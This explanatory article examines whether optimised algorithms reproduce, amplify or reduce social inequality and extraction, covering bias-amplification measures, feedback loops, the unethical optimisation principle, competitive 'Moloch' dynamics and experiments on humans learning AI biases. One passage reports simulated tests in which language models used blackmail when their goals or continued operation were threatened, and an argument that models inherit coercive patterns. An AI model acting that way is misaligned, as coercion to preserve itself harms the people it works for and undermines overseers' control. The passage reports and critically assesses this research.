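# Whether optimised systems reproduce or amplify existing social dominance and extractive patterns

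## What it means to reproduce, amplify or reduce a social pattern

Companies and public bodies use software to make or guide many decisions about people, such as who gets an interview or a loan, what a passenger pays, and which posts appear at the top of a feed. Developers rarely write a rule for every case. They choose a quantity, called the objective, and a computer searches for the settings that make it as large or as small as possible. The objective might be the share of correct predictions, or clicks, profit or votes, and the search is called optimisation. For about a decade, researchers in computer science, law, economics and philosophy have argued over whether these systems copy, enlarge or shrink the inequalities of the society around them, even when nobody wants to do harm.

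*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the usual steps from data to decision. A lender, for example, has records of past borrowers, with facts about each person, such as income, and whether they repaid. In training, an algorithm adjusts a formula until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. In deployment, the lender applies the formula to new applicants, whose outcomes are still unknown, and uses a simple rule to turn the predictions into decisions, such as approving everyone above a certain score.

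The recorded outcome is often a proxy for what people care about. A hospital that wants to know who is ill has records of whose care cost money, and a court that wants to know who will commit a crime has records of who was arrested. A system can predict the proxy very well and still do badly at predicting illness or crime. Developers typically optimise for accuracy and efficiency, as Baumann points out, and fairness is seldom part of the objective. That doesn't make a bad result certain. Baumann also worked with Allegheny County in Pennsylvania on an optimised system meant to get rental assistance to people more effectively.

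### Dominance, extraction and mere difference

Dominance means a lasting arrangement in which some parties hold more power, status or resources than others and can impose terms on them. The parties may be social groups, or a company and the people who depend on it for work. The psychologists Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto developed social dominance theory to explain dominance between social groups. According to their theory, every society with an economic surplus settles into a hierarchy in which some groups have more resources, social legitimacy and control over the use of force than others.

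Pratto, Stewart and Bou Zeineddine (2013), in *When Inequality Fails*, later disputed the theory's claim that such hierarchies are natural and inevitable, but kept its way of classifying institutions. An institution enhances hierarchy if it gives more good things to the advantaged or more bad things to the disadvantaged, and attenuates hierarchy if it does the opposite. Most financial institutions enhance hierarchy because they help people with money make more of it, while credit unions that serve poorer people attenuate it. The classification depends on an institution's effects, so announcing a mission to serve the poor does not change how a bank is classified. One can classify an algorithm in the same way without knowing its makers' motives.

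Extraction means gaining by taking value from others who cannot easily refuse, rather than by creating it. When a baker sells a loaf, both baker and customer are normally better off. If the only employer in a remote town cuts wages because the workers have nowhere else to go, it gains without producing anything more. Extraction differs from zero-sum competition, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss, as when two candidates compete for a fixed number of votes. The losing candidate has not suffered extraction, and extraction need not be zero-sum, since the victims may lose more than the taker gains.

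A difference between groups does not by itself show dominance or extraction. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives two useful examples in its chapter *Relative notions of fairness*. If one employer rejected left-handed applicants, people might find it arbitrary and irrational. If left-handers were also refused school places, credit and housing, handedness would start to fix their place in society, and the complaint would be far more serious. In the other example, an employer needs staff with a particular accounting credential, which members of one group hold more often. The resulting gap in hiring has a job-related reason, but that reason may not be good enough, because past exclusion may explain who holds the credential, and hiring on it would then add to an old injustice. A disparity is therefore a reason to look further.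 Establishing dominance would require evidence that the arrangement lasts and that one side can impose terms. For extraction, there would have to be evidence of a loss that people cannot easily avoid.

### Compared with what?

Suppose that 1,000 qualified people apply for 100 posts, and that 400 of them, or 40%, belong to a certain group. In the past, managers gave that group 20% of the posts. The firm now tries out three models. (All the numbers are invented.)

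| Who chooses | Posts to the group | Group's chance of a post | Others' chance | Gap in points | Change from past managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past managers | 20 | 5.0% | 13.3% | 8.3 | – |
| Model A | 20 | 5.0% | 13.3% | 8.3 | 0 |
| Model B | 10 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 12.5 | +4.2 |
| Model C | 30 | 7.5% | 11.7% | 4.2 | −4.2 |

Compared with the managers, Model A reproduces the pattern, Model B amplifies it and Model C reduces it. Yet all three give the group less than 40% of posts, its share of qualified applicants. It is accurate to say either that Model C halves the gap, using the managers as the baseline, or that it gives the group a quarter fewer posts than that 40% share. "Amplify" is therefore meaningless without a stated baseline. "Bias" is a looser word, and *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) defines it broadly enough to cover any disparate performance or outcome along lines of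 race, gender or other attributes.

Most studies use one of four baselines: the training data, the human practice that the system replaced, the true rate in the world, or the same service without the algorithm.

**The training data.** Computer scientists usually have this one in mind. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, reduce it to a subtraction:

amplification = gap in the model's outputs − gap in the training data

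A positive result means the model amplifies the gap, a result near zero means it preserves the gap, and a negative result means it shrinks or reverses the gap. The last column of the table gives this result, with the managers' decisions as the training data.

A model fitted to data can exaggerate the patterns in that data. Wang and colleagues studied software that scores science answers, including answers from pupils who are still learning English. Only about 3.76% of the learners' answers were high-scoring, and these made up less than 1% of all answers. Training minimises the average error, which mistakes on such a small set barely affect, so the model can come to treat the phrasing of fluent pupils as a sign of knowledge. It then marks down good answers by learners and marks up weak answers by everyone else, and both errors widen the gap between the two groups' scores. *A Systematic Study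 of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) reports controlled experiments in which the strength of amplification varied with a model's accuracy, its capacity and the amount of training data. Amplification appeared mainly where a person's group was easier to recognise than the thing the model was supposed to predict.

When the baseline is the training data, a model that copies an unfair record exactly scores zero for amplification, so Model A would pass. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model that assigns a label at different rates to men and women amplifies bias only if those rates differ from the rates in its data. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, see this as partly an advantage, because a perfectly accurate model never counts as amplifying and the measure therefore does not conflict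 with accuracy. They also warn that the measure treats the correlations in the data as correct, which makes it a poor guide to who should get what.

Even when the training data is the agreed baseline, the measured amplification depends on which part of the data is used. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When they asked for an engineer, 10% of the pictures showed women, compared with 25% of the training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, so the model seemed to amplify the imbalance heavily. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. The captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. The researchers' prompts never mentioned gender, and among engineer images whose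 captions didn't mention it either, 10% showed women, the same as in the output. Across 62 occupations, average amplification fell from 12.57 percentage points to 4.35, about a third of the first estimate, when the researchers compared the outputs with training images whose captions resembled the prompts.

The unit used to report amplification also matters. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports an experiment on data from COMPAS, software that many US states and localities use to predict reoffending. The ratio between two racial groups' rates, where 1 would mean equality, was 0.4821 in the data and 0.3755 in the predictions of a standard statistical model trained on them. The shortfall from equality therefore grew from 0.5179 to 0.6245, which can be reported as a rise of either 10.66 percentage points or 20.58%. The paper infers that COMPAS probably amplifies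 by at least as much, because such models predict better than COMPAS. This inference assumes that a less accurate model amplifies more, which the experiment did not test.

A system can be compared with the human practice it replaces, which may differ from the practice recorded in its training data. A firm may buy a model trained on other firms' records, or its managers may have changed their habits since the records were made. This is usually the comparison that matters when deciding whether to use a system, and a quite imperfect model can be the better choice if the people it replaces were worse.

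One way to judge a system is to compare its outputs with the **true rate** in the world. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compared ten language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) with US national surveys on drug use, health and income. It split the association between race or sex and an outcome into three parts: a direct part, a part that runs through education or income, and a part that reflects differences such as age. Where the real pattern put a group at a disadvantage, the models amplified between 15% and 44% of the effects and reversed between 7% and 44%, depending on the model.

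Shrinking or reversing a gap in a model's output is an improvement only if the gap in the output was itself the problem. In the health survey, Black and Hispanic respondents had a risk of diabetes 5.7 points higher than White respondents along the direct pathway. In data generated by Qwen 3.5 27B, their risk was 1.8 points lower. The disadvantage is missing from the generated data, but nobody's health has improved, and a medical tool that relied on such estimates could overlook patients who need care.

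True rates are also hard to obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that one has to ask whether the data on group differences are accurate and, if they are, what caused the differences. The same questions apply to the 40% in the hiring example, which depends on somebody's test of who is qualified.

Researchers can compare an optimised system with the same service without the algorithm. For example, they can compare a ranked feed with the same posts in chronological order, or prices set by software with prices set by hand. This isolates what the optimisation adds, provided that nothing else differs between the two versions. Often there is no earlier human decision to use as a comparison, since no editor ever chose posts for each user individually.

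### Feedback loops

These comparisons take a single snapshot, but many systems go on learning after deployment. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs change the data or behaviour it later learns from. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops by what the decision acts on:

- **Sampling loop:** decisions change who takes part, as when people whose accent a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it, and it then learns only from everyone else.
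- **Individual loop:** decisions change the people themselves, as when recommended articles shift a reader's opinions.
- **Feature loop:** decisions change what is on record about people, as when a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score.
- **Model loop:** decisions determine which cases enter the training data, as when a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, or police record crime mainly where they patrol.
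- **Outcome loop:** decisions change the outcome that the system predicted, as when a borrower rated as risky gets a higher interest rate and defaults because of it.

Whether a loop does lasting damage depends on how each round changes the gap. After ten rounds, a gap of 10 points grows to about 26 if each round multiplies it by 1.1, but shrinks to about 3.5 if each round multiplies it by 0.9. Real gaps seldom grow for ever, because shares cannot pass 100% and markets run out of customers. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask where a loop settles and whether that outcome is acceptable.

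Their simulation of a recommender system produced different results in its two versions. In the sampling version, 1,000 users were split almost equally into two groups, one less interested on average in the item on offer. Users who got no recommendation left, and new users tended to resemble those already there. After 10,000 steps the less interested group had shrunk from 504 people to 89, where it stabilised. In the feature version, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, but each recommendation added accurate information, and the error almost disappeared. The researchers chose the rules of both versions, so the results don't indicate how common either outcome is on real platforms. They do show that a feedback loop can remove a bias or entrench one, and that a stable system can still be unequal.

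### What "without malicious intent" covers

No one in that simulation wanted the smaller group to disappear. Pagan and colleagues stress that feedback loops arise from how repeated decisions work and don't need a hostile outsider to start them. Some loops do involve people who respond strategically, but out of self-interest rather than malice, such as borrowers who open extra credit lines to improve their scores.

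People who cause harm through ignorance, indifference or competitive pressure act without malicious intent. An engineer may not know that spending records understate how ill some patients are. A manager may know and do nothing because fixing the problem is nobody's job. A company may dislike what its pricing software does but keep it for fear of losing business to rivals that use the same software. By contrast, an employer who sorts applicants by first name to keep women out is discriminating on purpose, even if the software never receives a field marked "sex". The difference can be hard to see from outside, because a firm that has learned of a harm and carries on may look much like one that wanted it.

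## Why harm might need no ill will: inherited records, proxies and competition

Harm that nobody intends might come from the records a system learns from, the harmful effects its objective leaves out, or competition between the firms that use it. These causes can operate together, but they call for different remedies, and one can accept one explanation and reject the others.

### Inherited records

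According to the argument from inheritance, an old ranking of groups can pass into new decisions even if nobody involved believes in it. Institutions that treated groups unequally also kept the records that developers now use for training. A system does well in training by matching the patterns in those records, however they arose, and organisations then use its outputs to decide who gets what. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) quotes the scholar Ruha Benjamin, who thinks that people once deepened racial inequality more openly, and that it now persists because those who design and adopt such systems do not think carefully about systemic racism.

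An algorithm can carry past injustice into new decisions even when its records are accurate and nobody using it bears any malice. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a hypothetical bank whose algorithm grants fewer loans to members of an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. But members of the minority do worse on those measures because of discrimination at school, at work and in housing, and this makes them less likely to repay. The algorithm predicts repayment accurately, and people disagree about whether to call it biased, but its decisions still add to the wealth gap between the groups.

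Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, doubts that a neutral record exists to go back to. Someone has to decide what to measure, which categories to use and what context to throw away when cleaning the data. The phrase "bias in, bias out" obscures these choices, because it suggests that the data have departed from a correct description of society and that repairing them would solve the problem. Birhane points out that most of the people making such decisions come from privileged groups, and thinks they are badly placed to recognise injustices they have not experienced. *Five views on the foundations of data science* notes, in its account of this argument, that leaving the data as they are is also a choice.

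Birhane's alternative, relational ethics, draws on Black feminist thought and on ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophy in which a person exists through relationships with others. Data scientists who followed it would start with the people a system harms most and find out why a pattern exists before using it to make predictions. They would also ask what the system is for. For example, software that detects pedestrians makes more errors with dark-skinned people. Better training pictures might make self-driving cars safer for them, but the same improvement in a surveillance camera could make their lives worse.

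Mohamed and colleagues trace the inheritance further back, to colonial rule. Scholars use "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlasted that rule, such as racial hierarchies and assumptions about whose knowledge counts. Mohamed and colleagues use "algorithmic coloniality" for the way algorithms carry these patterns into politics, new labour markets and the allocation of resources. They compare technology companies to a metropole, the centre of an empire, and consumers and civil society to its periphery.

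Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias think the harm begins when companies collect the data. They use the term "data colonialism" for the continuous extraction of economic value from human life through data (Couldry and Mejias, 2022). On this view, a company could still be taking something from its users even if it predicted perfectly and treated them all alike. Couldry and Mejias see these practices as part of a centuries-old relationship between colonialism and capitalism, while other critics describe much the same practices as a new form of capitalism. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, quotes a description of data colonialism as "an emerging social order".

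One objection is that the comparison stretches the word "colonialism" too far. Mohamed and colleagues list the marks of historical colonialism as the seizure of territory, the exploitation of nature and labour, and direct control of social structures. A company that records clicks does not seize anyone's land, and its users still have whatever the data describe. Defenders can reply that they are claiming a continuity in relations of power, not an equal degree of violence. Mohamed and colleagues also warn that talk of metropole and periphery can reduce people's lives to crude pairs such as "the West and the rest".

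"Extraction" is easier to test. Someone who gladly shares their location to get directions probably benefits, but workers who must accept constant tracking to keep their jobs may well be worse off.

A more practical objection is that developers can correct the records or build a system that counteracts them. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* defends medical algorithms that deliberately perform better for disadvantaged patients than for advantaged ones, but only if they serve health equity and the final decisions clinicians make with their help are fair. Inheritance is therefore a default that people can change, at least when they know about the problem and have the data to fix it.

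Birhane accepts that such repairs can be part of the remedy but thinks them far too small, since correcting a lending model does not change schools or wages. That is true, but it makes the broadest version of the argument hard to test. If a system that widens a gap counts as evidence of inherited injustice, and one that narrows a gap counts only as a partial repair, no result could count against the claim. An experiment can refute the narrower version, that a system's disparities follow those in its training records.

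Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that language models inherit coercive patterns from human writing. These models train on a large share of what people have written, including treaties, contracts, legal disputes and histories. Much of that text shows people cooperating, but a good deal shows one side imposing terms on another. In simulated tests, researchers have seen language models use blackmail when their goals or continued operation were threatened. Sornette and colleagues regard blackmail as the extreme end of a range that includes ultimatums, debt traps and the take-it-or-leave-it contracts of monopolists. They argue that further training on human ratings makes a model favour cooperative patterns but does not erase the coercive ones. They expect a model to be helpful in ordinary conversation but to turn to coercion when stakes are high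 and power is unequal.

The explanation is plausible, but blackmail in a test doesn't establish it, because a model might also make a threat if doing so serves the goal it was given. A more direct test would be to train similar models with and without the coercive texts and compare their behaviour.

### Costs that the objective leaves out

An optimiser compares options only by their effect on the objective. If the objective is profit and doesn't include customers' stress, the optimiser will choose an option that earns one more penny, however much stress it causes. This requires no ill will towards customers. A proxy causes the same problem, because whatever it fails to measure is also left out of the comparison.

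An optimising system looks for the highest score, and some options score highly because they shift a burden onto someone else. The system can therefore choose harmful options more often than random choice would, even if they are rare. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical argument that a system that maximises risk-adjusted return (profit after allowing for risk) is disproportionately likely to choose an unethical strategy, unless its objective allows sufficiently for that danger. One of the paper's examples is software that sets insurance prices. There are legitimate reasons to charge people different prices, but exploiting a customer's psychology or reluctance to shop around may also be profitable.

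Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if stakeholders might later punish its use, for instance with fines or a boycott. The software doesn't know about the penalty. Leaving aside ordinary errors of prediction, it therefore sees

apparent return = true return + expected penalty

An ethical strategy has no penalty. If ethical and unethical strategies are equally good on average after penalties are subtracted, software that leaves out the penalties will rate the unethical ones higher on average, by the size of the missing penalty.

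In this example with invented numbers, one strategy in a hundred is unethical. Apparent returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for ethical strategies and 1 for unethical ones. The system tries a number of strategies and picks the one with the highest apparent return.

| Strategies tried | Typical best return | Chance that the best is unethical |
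|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 48% |

The share of unethical strategies in the pool is the same in every row, but the risk rises because they make up a larger share of the strategies with the highest returns. With these two bell curves, an unethical strategy is e^(*x* − 0.5) times as likely as an ethical one to have a return close to *x*. At a return of 4, that is about 33 times. The pool holds 1 unethical strategy for every 99 ethical ones, so the odds that a strategy with a return near 4 is unethical are about 33 to 99, or one chance in four. At a return of 5, the factor is about 90 and the odds are about 90 to 99, which is close to even.

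Beale and colleagues measure the effect with an "unethical odds ratio", which divides the odds that the chosen strategy is unethical by the odds that a strategy picked at random from the pool is unethical. The ratio is about 32 for 10,000 strategies and about 90 for a million. If returns are normally distributed, the chance of an unethical choice approaches certainty as the number of strategies grows, provided that unethical strategies have returns that are even slightly higher on average or even slightly more variable.

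The result depends on several conditions that real markets may not meet. The basic model assumes that returns are independent, but if a million strategies are small variations on ten ideas, the effective number of strategies may be much lower than a million. The journal version, *An unethical optimization principle*, also specifies that the system tests strategies at random, whereas many real programs use earlier results to guide the search.

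The shape of the distribution matters as well. Some returns are fat-tailed, which means that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. For one family of such distributions, the odds ratio settles at

(1 + *γ*)^*ν*

where *γ* is the extra spread of unethical returns and *ν* is smaller when the tail is fatter. If *ν* is 7, an extra spread of 5% gives a ratio of about 1.4, and an extra spread of 50% gives about 17. In a pool where 1% of strategies are unethical, the chance of choosing one would then settle near 1.4% or 15%. If unethical strategies have a higher average but no extra spread, the ratio eventually falls to 1 and the effect vanishes. When the best returns run into the hundreds, a head start of 1 makes almost no difference.

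The obvious remedy is to include the missing cost in the objective. In the example, subtracting the full expected penalty of 1 lowers the risk for 10,000 strategies from 24% to 1%, and subtracting half of it lowers the risk to about 6%. But the penalty is hard to estimate in advance. Beale and colleagues cite $276 billion in penalties on Western banks for 11 types of misconduct, most of it too early to have involved AI. Even penalties that large had not deterred the banks. The principle does at least suggest where regulators could look for unethical strategies. Since optimisation brings these strategies to the top, the 100 highest-scoring strategies will usually include more of them than a random 100.

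However, if "unethical" means "likely to attract a penalty", a strategy may count as ethical when it harms people who cannot sue, leave or organise a boycott, who are also the people most exposed to extraction. The mathematics still works if one replaces the penalty with the value that a strategy takes from them, because taking it still raises the apparent return. The remedy changes, though, because a firm has a selfish reason to subtract a fine that it expects to pay, but not a loss that will always fall on someone else.

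### Competition

A conscientious firm could subtract that loss anyway, but according to the argument from competition, it may then lose to firms that don't. The premises are that a harmful practice brings an advantage, that at least one rival will use it, and that firms without the advantage shrink or close. The conclusion is that the practice will spread even if every manager dislikes it.

The best-known version of the argument is *Meditations on Moloch*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014). Alexander takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for systems that everyone hates and everyone helps to sustain. One example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter that stops one farm's pollution costs $300 a month.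 If every farm installs one, each earns $700.

Then one farmer switches off the filter. That farmer saves $300 and loses $1 to dirtier water, a net gain of $299, while the other 999 farms lose $1 each. Every other farmer would also gain $299 by switching off, however many have already done so. Once more than 300 have switched off, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they earned when all the filters were running. A voluntary pact doesn't help, because each farmer earns the most by breaking it while everyone else keeps it.

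The farmers mainly hurt one another, but in markets the losses may fall on people who aren't competing. For example, suppose two insurers can each buy software that identifies loyal customers who won't notice a price rise. An insurer that raises those customers' prices can spend the extra money on cheap introductory offers, which win new customers from its rival. The profits below are invented.

| Insurer A | Insurer B | A's profit | B's profit | Loyal customers' loss |
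|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | Declines | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Uses it | Declines | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| Declines | Uses it | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Uses it | Uses it | 7 | 7 | 10 |

If B declines, A earns 14 by using the software and 10 by declining. If B uses it, A earns 7 by using it and 4 by declining. A therefore earns more with the software whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up using it and earning 7, when each could have earned 10 if both had declined, and the loyal customers lose the most.

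The insurers in this example would welcome a rule that bound them both. If each earned 12 in the last row instead, they would have no reason to want one, because both would gain at the customers' expense. Competition would then explain why neither dares to stop, but not why they would oppose a ban.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes what makes such situations hard to escape. Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to continue no matter which people, firms or machines carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may take the lead, and anyone who wanders off will hurry to catch up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to do so alone.

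Competitive pressure can also cause harm without ill will. If one insurer gives up the software, it loses customers to another that uses it, and the practice continues there. Critch's stories are about automated companies that escape human control entirely, but the same reasoning applies to a single industry. Replacing one manager or repairing one firm's software may accomplish little, so Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as improving individual systems.

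AI could strengthen competitive pressure. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024) points out that shoppers are not very sensitive to small price differences, which leaves companies some room to treat their workers well. Better price-comparison tools might remove that room, making many workers worse off for small savings to customers. Companies might also use AI to find cheap pesticides whose harms are harder to trace to the company. The page adds that AI might also ease some of these conflicts, for example by giving rivals in an arms race better information about who is ahead, and that it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

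The main objection to the argument is that competition also punishes exploiters. A baker who sells bad bread loses customers to the baker next door. If the loyal customers in the example could see what the software did and switch easily, the insurer that declined might earn more than the one that didn't. Extraction often depends on too little competition, as with the only employer in a remote town. The argument is strongest where firms compete for one group of people by taking from another group that cannot see the harm or leave. The advantage from exploitation must also be large, because a firm with comfortable margins can forgo a small one for years.

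People aren't purely selfish, either. Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that the outlook improves if people are assumed to be 95% selfish rather than 100%. If that means farmers give their own profits a weight of 95% and other people's a weight of 5%, it isn't enough to save the lake, because each farmer would still count switching off the filter as a gain of $284 against a loss of $50. Farmers would need to give others a weight of about 23% before they kept their filters on, though a smaller weight would be enough if switching off the filter saved them less money.

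Rules can change the payoffs more reliably. Suppose a regulator fines each insurer 5 for using the software. If its rival declines the software, an insurer now gets 9 by using it and 10 by declining. If its rival uses it, the insurer gets 2 by using it and 4 by declining. Each insurer therefore does better by declining, whatever the other does. The regulator must be able to detect use of the software, and insurers may lobby against the fine. Critch notes that some robust processes are beneficial, and endorses a proposal for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

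### What each argument predicts

The arguments make different predictions about where harm will appear and what will reduce it.

| Argument | Expected pattern | What should reduce the harm | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited records | Disparities resemble those in the training records | Better records, with the same objective | The disparity is absent from the records, or remains after developers correct them |
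| Missing costs | Harm falls on whatever the objective omits, and often grows as the system searches more options | An objective that includes the cost, with the same records | The harm stays the same when the objective changes |
| Competition | Firms that decline a harmful practice lose business, and others copy those that use it | A rule that binds every rival | Firms that decline do just as well, or a firm without rivals behaves the same way |

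A system that only inherits a disparity from its records should reproduce it at about its old size. If the disparity grows, something else must have contributed, such as a feedback loop or the way training handles small groups. If a harm appears nowhere in the records, the cause may be that the measure the system optimises leaves it out. If a practice continues in the industry after one firm gives it up, but stops when a rule covers every firm, competition is the most likely explanation.

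A single result may fit more than one argument. A hiring system could reject good candidates because it was trained on old records, because its objective rewards only speed, or because the employer fears falling behind competitors. The most informative studies therefore change one thing at a time, such as the system's objective, while keeping its training records the same. None of the arguments implies that harm always follows. A system that narrows a gap between groups is evidence against an argument only if that argument's conditions were present.

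## A slight human bias that a trained model enlarges and people learn back

A model trained on people's judgements can enlarge a slight bias in those judgements, and people who work with the model can then learn the larger bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, demonstrated both steps in experiments with 1,401 participants. Their main task did not involve social groups, which made the bias easier to measure because every question had a right answer.

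### From 53% to 61%

Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces. They saw each array for half a second, then judged whether its faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. That rate was about 57% in the first block of trials and fell to about 52% with practice.

Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them sad, it classified 65% as more sad. When they trained the network on the correct answers instead, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias (about 1 percentage point).

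Another 50 people did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more trials with the network. In each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched about a third of the time when the network disagreed. Their initial answers also shifted, averaging 56.3% "more sad" and rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. Participants gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that array, so they could not have been copying it and had instead learned to lean the same way.

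The bias did not grow when people learned only from other people. One group studied 100 answers from the original participants and then judged new arrays, choosing "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 53%. Another group saw the first group's answers, and its rate barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

To find out whether people were responding to the advice or to its reputation, Glickman and Sharot told two more groups the wrong source.

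| Real source of the advice | What participants were told | Own "more sad" answers, first to last block | Switched when the advice disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| Network | Another person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Another person | No significant change (average 51.5%) | 11% |

Both the answers and their stated source mattered. Human answers had no measurable effect when labelled as human, but shifted people's judgements by more than five points when the researchers attributed them to an AI. Some of the effect therefore depends on people's trust in AI, which may differ between tasks and change over time.

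### Why a small tilt grows

A network that cannot tell which label is right will match the most labels by guessing the more common one. Suppose that the images carry no information at all and that 53% of the labels are "sad". A network that always answers "sad" is right 53% of the time. One that answers "sad" at random for 53% of the images is right less often:

0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.502, or 50.2%

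The more accurate strategy turns a tilt of 3 points into one of 50.

Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by changing only the labels. When they switched 3% of the correct labels to "sad", the trained network had a bias of exactly 3 points. A network trained on random labels, 53% of them "sad", classified every array as sad. The participants' own answers, which were right 63% of the time, fell between these two sets in noise and produced the bias of 15 points. The tilt in the labels was the same each time, so the noise explains why the biases differed.

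Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved a more general result. They considered two classes whose measurements follow bell curves, and worked out how often the most accurate possible classifier predicts the more common class. The answer depends on how common that class is and on how far apart the two averages are, measured in standard deviations. For a split of 53 to 47, their formula gives these figures:

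| Distance between the classes | Best possible accuracy | Cases assigned to the more common class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 53% |
| 1 | 69% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 89% |
| 0 | 53% | 100% |

Removing this kind of amplification always makes the classifier less accurate, so when accuracy is the only objective, the best classifier exaggerates the bias.

That may not fully explain the result for the faces, however. The network matched 69% of participants' answers, and the table gives about 55% "sad" at that accuracy, not 65%. The comparison is rough because faces need not follow bell curves. Leino and colleagues found another source of amplification. When training data are scarce, a standard training method gives too much weight to weak clues. If most of these clues point towards one class, the model predicts that class too often, even when both classes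 are equally common. Developers can remove this excess without losing accuracy. In a network that labelled photographs of celebrities as "attractive" or not, discarding the overweighted clues removed 95% of the bias.

### What people pick up, and what they keep

People can learn accuracy from a machine in the same way. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in random directions. Participants again gave their own estimates first. Their average overestimate grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased program, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate one. The program with random errors had no significant effect, presumably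 because there was no pattern to learn. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was about equal.

In their last main experiment, which dealt with a social stereotype, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. In the United States, men of all races hold about 44% of such jobs. Participants looked at six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty of them then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. Among 50 others who viewed abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

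A random choice among six faces would have picked the White man about 17% of the time, so participants already preferred him before the pictures strengthened that preference. But the researchers had told participants that the pictures showed financial managers before asking them about financial managers, so some may simply have used the pictures as evidence or guessed what the experiment was about. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

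Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep an AI's bias after they stop receiving its advice. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, using a simple rule based on whether most cells were dark or light. A supposed AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. People without advice misjudged those samples 6% of the time, compared with 35% for people with it. After the researchers removed the advice, people who had never received it made errors 5% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had. The previously advised group also tended to extend the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

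In a further experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the advice stopped. Practising alone beforehand did not protect people, who misjudged 7% of the difficult samples without help and 37% once the advice began. About 81% of participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, but many of them still followed it.

### How researchers learned to measure amplification

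Computer scientists had been measuring the model's part in this process for several years. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied programs that describe what is happening in a photograph. For each activity, they calculated a bias score:

*b*(cooking, woman) = images of women cooking ÷ (images of women cooking + images of men cooking)

The score was 0.66 in the training images and 0.84 in the program's descriptions of new ones, an amplification of 0.18. They then averaged this difference over every activity that one gender dominated in the training data:

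mean amplification = (1/*N*) × Σ (*b* in predictions − *b* in training data)

where *N* is the number of activities. The result was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 in a similar test with objects. Activities that were already lopsided, with at least 70% of one gender, had a higher average of 0.072. Zhao and colleagues then required the gender ratios in the predictions to stay close to those in the training data. This cut the amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

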